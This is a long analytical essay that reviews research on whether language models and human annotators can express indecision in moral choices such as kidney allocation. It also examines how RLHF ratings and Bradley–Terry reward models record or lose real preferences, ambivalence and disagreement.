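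The models chose to flip the coin in very few cases, whereas people in that survey did so 30% of the time. Claude 3.5 Haiku flipped more than the other models, but substantially less than people. Dickerson and colleagues also varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B never flipped at either the lowest or the highest temperature. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 flipped almost every time at the highest temperature, but they also produced a lot of gibberish, so those flips are weak evidence of indecision.

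Perhaps the models would decline more often if the option gave a reason. Dickerson and colleagues replaced the coin with four alternatives:

- "Both patients deserve the kidney"
- "Neither patient deserves the kidney"
- "Both patients are too similar"
- "I need more information"

The models rarely chose any of the alternatives, although the wording made some difference for Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash. None of them would suit Ines. An option such as "there are strong reasons on both sides" would have tested more directly whether a model expresses ambivalence when it can.

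Some models decided by a single feature, so the other features couldn't create a conflict, which may help to explain why these models rarely declined to choose. In another experiment, the patients differed in age, drinking and general health. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 consistently favoured the younger patient whatever the other features were, and Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B always favoured the lighter drinker. The 289 people in the comparison also cared most about age, but they sometimes picked an older patient if the younger one drank a lot and had had cancer.

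But the result depends partly on the chat history. When the models saw each pair in a fresh chat, Gemini 1.5 Pro always flipped a coin on two pairs of patients who differed only in their drinking. DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B always did so on one. These pairs resemble the case of three drinks against four, where most people also want to flip. A model that has picked a patient several times in a row may continue the pattern, so fresh chats seem to be the better test.

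Some of the models chose decisively but changed their choices when the prompt was reordered. Without the option of a coin flip, Claude 3.5 Haiku changed its preferred patient on five of the 14 pairs when patient B's description came first. Gemini 2.0 Flash changed on six when the questions came in a different order, while Gemini 2.5 Pro never changed. In almost all the affected pairs, the patients had different numbers of dependants. A model can therefore pick the same patient in nearly all of 60 identical runs and still have no firm preference between the two.

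An oddity in the temperature results makes some of these details less certain. In one pair, GPT-4o chose the lighter drinker in every run at the default temperature of 1 and the heavier drinker in every run at temperature 0. At temperature 0, a model gives its most likely answer, which should also be its most frequent answer at temperature 1. Several other models also switched their choice on this pair, so something besides the temperature probably differed between the runs.

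All these models date from 2024 or the first half of 2025. Nobody seems to have published a repeat with models released in 2026, so the low rates may not hold for current systems. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Fair and Reliable Organ Allocation* (2025) criticises this kind of experiment for using simplified cases, and tests models on real clinical data instead. But it requires a model to select one recipient or rank all the candidates, and neither task lets the model decline.

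### What fine-tuning changes

Dickerson and colleagues also tried to train four open models to reproduce people's indecision: Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 3 14B and Gemma 3 27B. They fine-tuned the models on the first 30 answers from each of the 132 people who had the option to flip a coin in McElfresh and colleagues' second study, then tested them on each person's last ten. Fine-tuning raised the accuracy of the best model, Qwen 3 14B, from 45% to 66%. The other three reached 56–59%. A small neural network trained only on the survey data got 67%, so the language models' general knowledge gave them no advantage on this task.

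None of the four models flipped a coin before fine-tuning. Afterwards all of them did so fairly often, but mostly on the wrong questions. More than 60% of their flips were on questions where the person had chosen a patient, and they failed to flip on more than 75% of the questions where the person had flipped. People in the first survey flipped on 30% of answers. If the rate was similar here, about 30% of a model's flips would match the person's by chance, and less than 40% of these models' flips did.

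This counts less against the models than it might seem to, because they saw only the two patients and had no information about who was answering. If three people in ten would flip on a given pair, no model can work out from the pair alone which three. A more informative test would check whether the models flipped more often on pairs where more people flipped. That would require several people to judge the same pair, but in this survey everyone judged a different set.

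In a separate test, Dickerson and colleagues gave models 20 of a person's answers in the prompt and asked them to predict the other 20. With the coin among the possible answers, eight models got between 43% and 54% right. Gemini 2.5 Pro did seven points better than it had without examples, while GPT-4o did three points worse. A small network trained on the same 20 answers got 76% right, so the examples contained useful information about the person that the language models failed to use.

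That 76% also helps to explain why a network of the same size scored worse than guessing in McElfresh and colleagues' study. It probably got most answers right there too, but when it was wrong it gave the correct answer almost no probability, which sharply lowers log-likelihood. Such overconfidence is a serious fault in a system that is supposed to recognise doubt.

### Tragic, taboo and routine trade-offs

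Another way to study indecision is to ask how hard a choice is. Hubbard, Kidd and Stupu did this in *Crocodile Tears*, a Harvard Kennedy School working paper, using a method from moral psychology based on sacred values, which people treat as absolute and refuse to trade for money or convenience. A **taboo trade-off** sets a sacred value against an ordinary one, such as letting a richer patient buy a place at the front of the kidney queue. A **tragic trade-off** sets two sacred values against each other, as when two patients need the only kidney. A **routine trade-off** involves only ordinary values, such as a hospital choosing between two office suppliers.

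In April 2025, Hubbard and colleagues ran GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.2 90B 15 times each. The models played a manager making decisions like whether to spend a limited budget on safety at work or on protecting the environment. They rated how hard each decision was and marked their choice on a sliding scale. Hubbard and colleagues had no human participants, so they compared the models with published results from an earlier study, in which people found tragic trade-offs the hardest, then routine ones, then taboo ones. Taboo trade-offs tend to be easy because people choose the sacred value.

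| Model | Tragic | Taboo | Routine | Trials with the human order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.60 | 2.06 | 5.61 | 1 of 15 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 5.20 | 2.93 | 5.42 | 5 of 15 |
| GPT-4o | 5.37 | 2.62 | 4.88 | 13 of 15 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 3.60 | 1.60 | 3.80 | 5 of 15 |
| All four | 4.69 | 2.30 | 4.93 | 24 of 60 |

All four models rated taboo trade-offs as much easier than routine or tragic ones, but they differed on which of those two was harder. GPT-4o usually ranked the three kinds in the same order as people did, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always rated routine trade-offs as harder than tragic ones. In the overall average, tragic and routine trade-offs are about equally hard, which doesn't describe either of these models well.

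On tragic trade-offs, the models leaned towards option 1 in 52 of the 60 trials, stayed at the midpoint in six and leaned towards option 2 in two. People in the earlier study had split roughly evenly. Hubbard and colleagues conclude that the models are more certain than humans and only appear to agonise over the decision.

The evidence that the models were more certain than people is weak. The models favoured the same option from trial to trial, but not strongly. On the sliding scale, where low numbers favour option 1 and the midpoint appears to be 4, their average was 2.65 for tragic trade-offs and 1.48 for taboo ones, so they were less committed when two sacred values were at stake. The even split among people also doesn't show that any of them were in doubt.

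People can also be consistent when a choice is difficult. The interviewee who gave the kidney to the patient with a dependant, and expected to sleep badly afterwards, might make the same choice every time and still be sincerely distressed. If a model rates a decision as hard but keeps choosing the same option, that consistency alone doesn't show that the rating is a pretence.

The position of the options may explain some of the agreement. When the models leaned either way, they favoured option 1 more often than option 2 in all three kinds of trade-off. Even on routine trade-offs, where no sacred value favoured option 1, they leaned towards it in 26 trials and towards option 2 in three. On tragic trade-offs, option 1 always protected people from immediate danger, either at work or from floods. Hubbard and colleagues don't report swapping the options, so they can't separate a preference for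 safety from a preference for the first option.

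## What the ratings used to train language models measure

Because the kidney surveys repeated their questions, they could show who changed their answers. Developers who train language models rarely ask an annotator about the same output twice, and a single rating from Ines, who is torn, can look exactly like one from Karl, who has no view. In their position paper, *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should check whether a rating expresses a preference at all before combining it with others.

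RLHF relies on three assumptions: annotators have preferences about the responses, the rating task captures those preferences, and combining the ratings recovers the truth when annotators disagree. Many researchers now dispute the last assumption because people's values differ. Ghafouri and colleagues question the other two. They start from Philip Converse's 1964 finding that people who answered the same political questions at different times often gave barely related answers. Many apparently had no opinion and answered anyway. Such an answer is called a non-attitude. If a rating is a non-attitude, no method of averaging or personalising can recover a preference from it.

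### Four kinds of answer and four checks

The paper sorts ratings into four categories and proposes a different treatment for each. Each example in the table shows two or three scores that one person gave to the same reply.

| Category | What produced the rating | Example (scores out of 100) | Proposed handling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Non-attitude | The annotator has no preference but has to answer | A greeting in reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
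| Constructed preference | The annotator forms a view on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | Improve the question and interpret the answer with caution |
| Measurement artefact | The annotator misread the reply or misunderstood the task | A reply that only repeated the user's message: 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen annotators |
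| Genuine preference | The annotator has a real view, which may not be settled | A reply agreeing with a political statement: 63 and 85 | Train on it and represent differences between people |

Constructed preferences still carry some information. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who picks response A in 75% of contexts can have a weak preference for A, and that training on it is defensible. But a person with no view, or one who tends to pick whichever response comes first, could make the same choices.

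They propose four consistency checks to tell such cases apart:

- **Temporal consistency:** the annotator rates the same item again later. Large changes suggest a non-attitude.
- **Framing consistency:** the annotator rates the same content in different words. Large changes suggest a constructed preference.
- **Order consistency:** the annotator sees the same options in a different order. Changes suggest shortcuts or a misunderstanding of the task.
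- **Cross-item consistency:** the annotator rates different items that involve the same value. Unrelated answers suggest that the person has no coherent position, or has one that isn't settled.

On a 100-point scale, an annotator's consistency over time could be measured as the share of repeated items whose two ratings are within 15 points of each other. This check would not catch two annotators who each use "helpful" consistently, but one to mean informative and the other to mean emotionally supportive.

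The simplest check is cheap. By the paper's estimate, repeating 5% of the items would add $250 to a $5,000 annotation budget.

### Repeated ratings in PRISM

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in two existing datasets. One of them, from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), contains conversations that 1,500 people from 75 countries had with 21 language models. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the person rated every reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The slider recorded a score from 1 to 100, which the person didn't see. The highest-rated model then continued the conversation, giving two replies at each turn for the person to rate.

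Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 pairs of ratings in which one person had rated replies to very similar prompts. In 136 of them (20%), the scores were at least 15 points apart. Of these 136 pairs, 135 had identical prompts, but only 65 also had identical replies. More than half of the apparent inconsistencies therefore came from people giving different scores to different replies, which is how the sliders are meant to be used.

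The paper also reports that the typical PRISM annotator was inconsistent on 56% of such pairs, which is hard to reconcile with an overall rate of 20%. The higher figure seems to come from a much larger pool in an appendix, where 24,138 of 43,933 pairs count as inconsistent. Most of those pairs are probably different models' replies to the same message, since four replies to each of 8,011 opening messages would give about 48,000 pairs.

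A stricter search left 44 pairs in which the same model had given the same reply to the same prompt. The paper classifies 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. All 44 were selected because their scores differed by at least 15 points, so the 57% share of non-attitudes applies only to inconsistent ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge they can't estimate how common non-attitudes are among consistent answers.

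The classification also depends on judgments about the content, especially whether anyone could plausibly have a stable preference about it. All 18 greetings, thanks and similar exchanges were classified as non-attitudes, and none of the 18 cases about opinions, values or writing tasks were. The paper takes this as evidence that the categories capture a real distinction, but the evidence is weak because the type of content helped determine the category.

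Even the ratings of 10, 50 and 100 for the same greeting have other possible explanations. The person may have scored it relative to the other replies on the screen, or grown bored with it. The paper describes the repeats as separate occasions, but after the opening message both replies came from the same model, so some identical replies may have appeared side by side. A person shown two identical replies might well have scored one and neglected the other.

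Later evidence from the same participants is more encouraging. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited 530 of them back after two years and showed them what they had written in 2023 about how an AI system should behave. When asked, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. However, it is easy to agree with your own words, and 47% edited theirs when given the chance, mostly in small ways.

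Participants' judgments of particular conversations were less consistent. When they rated and ranked four models in the same trial, the two methods agreed on the best model 69% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. People can apparently have lasting views about how AI should behave and still be unsure which of four conversations they liked best.

### Similar requests in PluriHarms

The other dataset comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which people in the US rated how harmful various requests to an AI system were, on a scale from 0 to 100. No annotator saw the same request twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared seven pairs of similar requests. This gave 673 pairs of ratings from 100 annotators. In 240 pairs (36%), the two ratings were at least 15 points apart.

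However, only three of the seven pairs were meant to be equivalent. In each of the other four, one request was supposed to be worse, for example because it asked for a more graphic story about cruelty to a cat. In about 106 of the 240 cases, the annotator rated the worse request more than 15 points higher, just as the researchers expected. The prevalence figure counts these answers as inconsistent, while the framing analysis of the same ratings counts them as consistent. (The main text defines consistency on these pairs differently from the appendix, but only the appendix's definition fits the reported averages.)

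The three equivalent pairs are a better test. Of the paired ratings, 70.8% were within 15 points of each other, 12.5% differed by 16–30 points and 16.7% differed by more than 30. In one pair, both requests were for help with dangerously manipulating a nuclear reactor, and one annotator rated them 100 and 0. The second version scored 15 points lower on average, so something about it affected people's judgments. The wording may not have been the only cause, since the second version mentioned maximising power output, which could sound like a legitimate aim.

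Another pair was about finding security weaknesses in an app. More than a fifth of annotators gave the two versions ratings over 30 points apart, but the averages were almost equal, at 48 and 49, because some people rated the first version higher and others the second. They may have reacted to the wording in different ways, or just wavered, as people did over the kidney patients. Distinguishing between these explanations would require repeating a request in exactly the same words, which PluriHarms didn't do.

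Three pairs is also a very small sample, and a single researcher decided which requests were equivalent. A supplementary survey adds little because it had only 15 participants and two pairs of requests. Only two participants (about 13%) gave equivalent requests ratings at least 15 points apart, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's report that the average ratings shifted by 17.7 points.

### Filtering out inconsistent annotators

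Ghafouri and colleagues then asked whether inconsistency affects the labels that developers would train on. They grouped the PluriHarms requests into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated for each annotator and theme

inconsistency ratio = variance of the person's ratings within the theme ÷ variance expected from the same number of their ratings drawn at random.

A ratio near 1 means that someone's ratings vary as much within a theme as they do overall. Most annotators averaged below 1, so their ratings were at least somewhat more consistent within themes than overall.

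Annotators with below-median ratios rated requests 13 points more harmful than other annotators did. The paper also simulated panels of five annotators and took a majority vote on whether each request was harmful. Filtering out the inconsistent annotators reportedly flipped the majority label for 18.6% of requests. According to an appendix, 17 labels flipped when only the more consistent half voted, and 11 flipped when only the less consistent half did. The appendix doesn't make clear how these counts produce 18.6%.

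The ratio doesn't measure whether people repeat their answers, because the requests within a theme are different and some are worse than others. An annotator who rates five privacy requests 5, 20, 45, 70 and 95 may be judging each one carefully, yet the spread raises their ratio.

The link with leniency may partly result from how the ratio is calculated. Strict annotators probably give high scores to nearly every request in a harmful theme and low scores to harmless requests elsewhere. Their ratings therefore vary little within the theme but a lot overall, which produces a low ratio even if they are no more reliable than other annotators.

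The average ratings of the two halves of the annotators differ by over 13 points. The abstract reports this gap as the shift caused by filtering, but if the halves are equal in size, removing one moves the overall average by only about 6.6 points. To interpret the flipped labels, we would also need to know how many flip when a random half of the annotators is removed, because some labels on closely contested requests would flip anyway.

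The paper's statistics are another reason to be cautious about removing people. In its model of the inconsistency ratio, differences between themes account for about half of the variance that annotators' traits don't explain, and differences between annotators account for about 11%. Demographic, political and psychological traits barely predict the ratio. *Who and What?* (2026), a separate study of annotation, similarly attributes much of the variation in labels to how individuals respond to certain items, more than to annotators' characteristics or the items alone. If inconsistency depends mostly on the theme, revising or repeating the difficult items makes more sense than excluding people.

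Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still an open question whether filtering or weighting improves a reward model. They did not train one, so their results show that the choice of annotators can change the labels, but not that the filtered labels are better.

### Could it just be noise or inattention?

Existing models of annotator noise can give each annotator a separate reliability or allow some items to be harder than others. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that adding noise parameters is not enough, because the four categories need different treatment. A constructed preference gives some evidence of a person's values under a particular framing, whereas a non-attitude gives no evidence of them. They add that standard noise models are poorly suited to errors that lean towards leniency.

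The point about leniency is less convincing, because a model can include a term for how lenient each annotator is. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) describes a statistical framework that separates the difficulty of items from annotators' stable tendencies and from patterns of agreement between particular annotators. In its case study, disagreement was mostly systematic, not random. But even with such a model, nobody can tell from a single answer whether the annotator had a preference, so there is still a case for collecting repeated ratings.

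Another explanation is that annotators weren't paying attention. According to the paper, the inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks and answer clear-cut items consistently, and they vary with framing and type of content. This makes it less likely that carelessness fully explains them. But someone can pass an attention check and still rush through a greeting, and greetings and similar exchanges make up 18 of the 44 PRISM cases.

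### How filtering can remove ambivalent people

The temporal check could easily give the same result for Ines and Karl. If the weight Ines gives to each reason shifts between sessions, her two answers may differ as much as his. The paper allows for people like her, attributing its one genuine but unsettled case to "genuine ambivalence", but it identifies such cases partly by their moderate scores. Someone who sees strong reasons on both sides could instead give an extreme score each time, depending on which reason seems stronger at the time. On a value-laden question, the paper would probably classify that as a constructed preference.

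An automatic filter wouldn't make even that distinction. One of the paper's proposals is to multiply each annotator's contribution to training by a reliability score, so Ines and Karl would both lose influence whatever their reasons for changing their answers. Ghafouri and colleagues write that consistency is necessary but not sufficient for validity, which conflicts with their own category of genuine preferences that haven't settled.

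Filtering would probably distort the results most on contested questions. If many people are torn about a question, a filter keeps the ratings of those with firm views, and the remaining labels make the public look more decided than it is. Ghafouri and colleagues warn that filtering may discard valid information, and they recommend offering an "unsure" option. Ines would then not have to invent a score, but developers would still need to ask why she chose that option.

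### Disagreement as information

Research on human label variation takes a more favourable view of annotators who disagree. Barbara Plank introduced the term in 2022 for differences between labels that come from real ambiguity or different points of view, not from mistakes. Xu, Santosh and Plank give an example in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, in which 100 annotators judged whether "Advances in electronics come in waves" follows from a sentence saying that technological advances generally do. Of these, 82 thought it followed, 17 thought it might or might not be true, and one saw a contradiction. The answer depends on how closely electronics is tied to technological advances in general, so the minority weren't necessarily careless.

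The same paper cites research on two preference datasets in which annotators disagreed on over 30% of the examples, and pure error explained fewer than a quarter of those cases. Xu, Santosh and Plank want developers to publish each annotator's labels instead of only the majority's, and to record ties, since some options are incomparable or roughly equal. They consider this variation worth preserving as an end in itself (*Selbstzweck* in German), whether or not it improves a model's performance.

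There is some evidence that individual annotators have lasting habits. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) examined four people who labelled whether one sentence followed from another. Their agreement was only moderate, with scores of 0.31 to 0.41 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. One chose "neutral" most often and another "contradiction". In PluriHarms, Li and colleagues also found that predictions tailored to individuals were more accurate than predictions based on consensus. Tailoring would hardly help if the ratings were mostly random, but it could help if people merely used the scale differently, so this doesn't prove that the differences reflect values.

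Most of this work compares different people and reveals little about someone who disagrees with their own earlier answer. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, Shvets (2026) studied one expert who divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labelled each segment's function in the story, then repeated the task months later. The expert divided the texts in much the same places but gave the segments different labels. Both readings went through much the same sequence of functions but started one step apart, so the changes weren't random. A check that compared only the labels would have missed this pattern and made the annotator look unreliable.

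One reader of three myths can't show how often changed answers have such a structure, and a slider rating probably wouldn't reveal it. Asking annotators to explain their ratings might help. But Xu, Santosh and Plank report that explanations put disagreements in context without fully separating error from legitimate variation, and that no method yet does so reliably.

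## What a single reward score keeps and loses

Developers lose information when they turn comparisons into scores, even if every annotator has a real preference. Most use the Bradley–Terry model, which Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), treats as the canonical choice. The model's assumptions determine what a score can record about people like Ines.

### From a score to a probability

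The Bradley–Terry model assumes that each option has a fixed score and that something random disturbs each judgment. Suppose patients A and B have scores r(A) and r(B). On a particular occasion, A seems to be worth r(A) + ε(A) and B seems to be worth r(B) + ε(B), where the ε terms are random errors. The person picks whichever patient seems better, so they pick A when

r(A) − r(B) > ε(B) − ε(A).

How often that happens depends on the errors. If they are independent draws from the same Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, the difference between them follows a logistic distribution. This gives

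P(A over B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

The predicted probability that a person prefers one option to another depends only on the gap between the two options' scores. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Normally distributed errors would lead to a different formula, Thurstone's model of 1927.

In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) derive the Bradley-Terry formula by assuming that each annotator always answers the same way and that the randomness comes from which annotator answers. They add that the formula also follows if the randomness arises anew in each judgment. The formula therefore can't be used to distinguish a person who wavers from a group that disagrees.

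Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each comparison, the loss is

loss = −log P(chosen over rejected).

If the chosen response scores 2 points higher than the rejected one, the loss is 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13. When 70% of annotators choose A over B, the average loss is lowest if the model also predicts 70%, which requires A to score log(0.7 ÷ 0.3) = 0.85 points higher than B. The score gap therefore has to match the log-odds, the logarithm of the odds that an annotator chooses A.

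Direct preference optimisation, a popular alternative to RLHF, trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. It uses the same formula, so it has the same limits.

### Strength of preference and random mistakes

The score preserves how strong a preference is. A majority vote would record a 55% preference and a 95% preference as the same win, but the Bradley–Terry model gives them score gaps of 0.20 and 2.94. Scores also give predictions for pairs nobody has compared. If A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, the gaps add up to 1.69, so A should beat C 84% of the time.

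Random mistakes do little harm when there are many comparisons. If a fifth of all answers were coin flips, a 90% preference would show up as 82%, and the same option would still be ahead.

When preferences are very strong, an error of about one percentage point in the predicted preference for one pair can greatly change the prediction for another, as *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (2024) shows. Suppose people choose A over C 99% of the time and B over C 98% of the time. The model then implies that they would choose A over B 67% of the time. If the trained model instead gives 98.01% for A over C, the implied preference for A over B falls to 50%. If it gives 99.99%, the implied preference rises to 99.5%. (The paper reports 96% for this last case, but its formula gives 99.5%.)

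### A cycle that no score can fit

Suppose that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time. To reproduce these rates, the gaps r(A) − r(B), r(B) − r(C) and r(C) − r(A) would each have to be 0.85, for a total of 2.54. But the gaps always add up to zero, because each score is added once and subtracted once.

Training still produces a score for each option. If the data contain each pair equally often, the best-fitting scores predict as many wins for each option as it actually had. Each option wins 70% of its comparisons with one rival and 30% with the other, or half overall, so all three get the same score and the model predicts 50% for every pair. It would make the same predictions for three patients whom nobody could tell apart. The model's average loss on these data is 0.69, compared with 0.61 for a model that stored a separate probability for each pair.

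Pooled data can contain a cycle even when no individual has cyclic preferences. Suppose one annotator ranks three options A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A and a third ranks them C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) uses these two-thirds majorities to show how pooling can produce preferences that a single score can't represent.

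The 70% version can't arise in this way if the same group answers all three questions. Any consistent ranking agrees with at most two of the three majorities, so the three percentages can't average more than 66.7%. At 70%, some people must be systematically departing from a ranking, perhaps by following a rule like that of the employer in Tversky's example.

A more detailed reward model wouldn't remove the problem. Reward models usually score each response from a set of computed features, so two responses with the same features get the same score. Dong and colleagues show that more detailed features reduce the loss from merging different responses but expose more comparisons that no score can rank consistently. In their experiments on synthetic data and on preferences for jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, the total loss was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. With unlimited data,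 a score could ignore unhelpful detail, so the advantage of an intermediate level probably depends on limited data or imperfect training.

### What the fit converges to

The cycle example follows from a general rule. In *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, Xing (2026) states that scores can reproduce a set of choice probabilities exactly if and only if the log-odds add up to zero around every loop of comparisons. When they do, we can set one option's score to zero and find any other option's score by adding up the log-odds along any path to it. Otherwise, some paths to the same option give different scores.

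The rule can fail even when the majorities don't form a cycle. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time, A beats C 60% of the time and B beats C 88% of the time. A wins both its comparisons, but the log-odds around the loop add up to about 2.0. With equal amounts of data for each pair, the best fit puts B first and predicts that B beats A 53% of the time. This fit ranks options by their average share of wins, so B's large win over C counts for more than its narrow loss to A.

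Xing built this example, here converted from log-odds, to show what limited attention can do. In his model,

log-odds = default tendency + attention × true difference.

The default tendency includes habits such as picking the first option. In the example, this tendency is zero. A is far better than C, but the difference is hard to notice, as it might be if C were a fluent answer with a subtle error. People mostly choose correctly on every pair, but the reward model still ranks the wrong option first.

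More comparisons don't help once the assumptions fail. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that the fitted scores approach those whose predictions are closest on average to the real choice probabilities, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. The measure of closeness is KL divergence, which here is the extra loss from using the model's probabilities instead of the real ones.

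So the scores depend partly on which comparisons the developers asked people to make. In the 70% cycle, if 80% of the comparisons are between A and B and each of the other two pairs gets 10%, the best fit ranks A first, C second and B last. It predicts that people will choose A over B 66% of the time, which is close to the true 70%. But it also predicts that they will choose A over C 58% of the time, although they choose C 70% of the time. It also ranks C above B, although people choose B over C 70% of the time.

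Pukdee and colleagues checked their result on synthetic data. With 131,072 comparisons, the predicted probabilities were off by 2.8 percentage points on average when the data satisfied the Bradley–Terry assumptions and by 6.6 when they didn't. In both cases the learned scores approached their theoretical target, so a shortage of data wasn't the main cause of the remaining error in the second case.

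### What a 50% prediction can mean

When a reward model gives two responses the same score, it predicts that people will choose each half the time. Several quite different situations produce that prediction:

- People are indifferent, like Marta.
- People are ambivalent, like Ines, and sometimes one reason seems stronger and sometimes the other.
- The population is divided, and half the people firmly prefer each option.
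- People answer carelessly, or have no view, like Karl.
- One option is much better, but people can't see why.
- The option belongs to a cycle, and the fit has averaged away real majorities.

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that anonymous forced choices can't separate several of these cases. Their model describes each question by three quantities: how far people lean to one side on average, how much they persistently disagree with one another, and how often they would rather not choose either option. Single answers from anonymous people reveal only the average lean. It follows from their model that an even split is compatible with all three groups in this table.

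| Group | Two people give different answers | One person gives different answers when asked twice | People decline if they can |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone wavers evenly | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Two firm camps of equal size | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody prefers either option, so all pick at random | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Asking the same people twice identifies a divided population, and letting people decline to choose identifies those who have no strict preference. Saravanan and colleagues show that a developer needs to do both to measure all three quantities. They tested the method only on synthetic data, and it assumes that a person's two answers are independent given their underlying preferences. Someone who remembers their first answer and repeats it would look more settled than they are.

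The method also wouldn't distinguish Marta from Ines. Both might decline to choose, and Saravanan and colleagues put ties, refusals and incomparable options in the same category. A follow-up question about an extra month of waiting could distinguish them.

A forced choice may hide even more than the proof implies, because the proof assumes that people with no strict preference pick at random when they have to choose. In the survey by McElfresh and colleagues, many of those who would have flipped a coin seem to have leaned towards the same patient. Saravanan and colleagues acknowledge that when this happens, the average lean is mixed up with people's wish to decline to choose.

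Developers could add a tie option, which the basic Bradley–Terry model cannot represent. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) describes two extensions that give ties their own probability, which is highest when the scores are close. This suits Marta's tie, but someone who declines to choose because two strong reasons conflict would still be modelled as finding the options nearly equal.

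Response times might reveal how much two options differ even when the choices don't. Xing analysed 31,854 choices by 25 people who judged which of two bars was closer to a target angle. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close to the target and 1.4 seconds when the difference in closeness was largest. A single choice carried almost no information about the size of that difference. But this task has a correct answer, and a person torn between two kidney patients might be as slow as someone comparing nearly identical bars.

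In practice, a reward model may not predict 50% even when annotators are divided. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, trained Bradley–Terry reward models on two datasets with several annotators per comparison. The models favoured one response about as strongly when annotators disagreed as when they agreed. Developers often make this worse by keeping only the majority's choice, so that a three-to-one split looks unanimous. But the problem persisted when Zhang and colleagues trained on every annotator's answer.

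The study also tested a larger reward model, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B. It gave the response it scored higher an average probability of 84% when annotators agreed on a winner and 76% when most of them had called the comparison a tie. These averages can't fall below 50%, because they always refer to the higher-scoring response, but 76% is still far from the 50% that would represent a tie. The study and the models it tested date from 2024, so current reward models may do better.

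### The reasons that a choice leaves out

Two annotators can make the same choice for different reasons. One might give the kidney to A because A has dependants and the other because A is younger, but the dataset would contain two identical votes. A large set of choices can still show which reasons annotators tend to favour when those reasons conflict. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, looked for such patterns in Anthropic's HH-RLHF and in PKU-SafeRLHF, two datasets of human judgments about harmful or unsafe chatbot responses.

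The study used GPT-4o to judge which response in each pair better followed each of 21 principles, or whether neither did. The principles came from an earlier project and included "be helpful" and "reject cruelty". A pair is in *consensus* if at least one principle favours a response and none favours the other. It is in *conflict* if principles favour different responses, and in *indifference* if no principle favours either.

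Principles conflicted in about 15–20% of the pairs. For example, telling someone to take an aspirin may be more helpful, while telling them to see a doctor follows the principle of referring people to experts. Buyl and colleagues measured how often annotators sided with one principle over another in such conflicts, and called this the first principle's supremacy over the second. They then gave each principle a priority weight, so that the difference between two principles' weights predicts which one annotators will side with.

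In HH-RLHF, annotators gave the highest priority to rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty, though no principle took priority in every conflict. Being helpful, being obedient and protecting free speech ranked near the bottom, which is unsurprising because Anthropic collected this part of the data to reduce harm.

This could mean that individual annotators weigh the principles case by case. Because the analysis treats everyone who labelled a dataset as one annotator, it could also mean that each annotator has a strict order of priorities and that these orders differ. The priority weights also use the Bradley–Terry formula, applied to principles instead of responses. They would therefore also hide a cycle in which annotators put honesty above kindness, kindness above obedience and obedience above honesty.

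Two further measures compare annotators. *Arbitrariness* is the share of consensus pairs on which an annotator picks the response that the principles count against. *Discrepancy* is the share of principle pairs that an annotator ranks in the opposite order from the human annotators.

| Annotator | Arbitrariness, HH | Arbitrariness, PKU | Discrepancy, HH | Discrepancy, PKU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
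| Humans | 28.9% | 14.4% | – | – |
| Llama-3 8B reward model | 21.8% | 13.6% | 14.3% | 15.9% |
| Mistral-7B reward model | 22.9% | 13.1% | 20.5% | 16.1% |
| Llama-3 8B after RLHF | 67.3% | 50.3% | 71.2% | 51.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3% | 6.9% | 36.6% | 22.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.6% | 7.7% | 52.8% | 16.1% |
| GPT-4o | 0.7% | 0.9% | 35.1% | 25.1% |

People may have chosen arbitrarily on fewer of these pairs than the human figures (up to 28.9%) suggest. An annotator may have had a good reason that isn't among the 21 principles, or GPT-4o may have misjudged how a principle applied. GPT-4o's own score is close to zero because it supplied the judgments that define the consensus, as Buyl and colleagues acknowledge.

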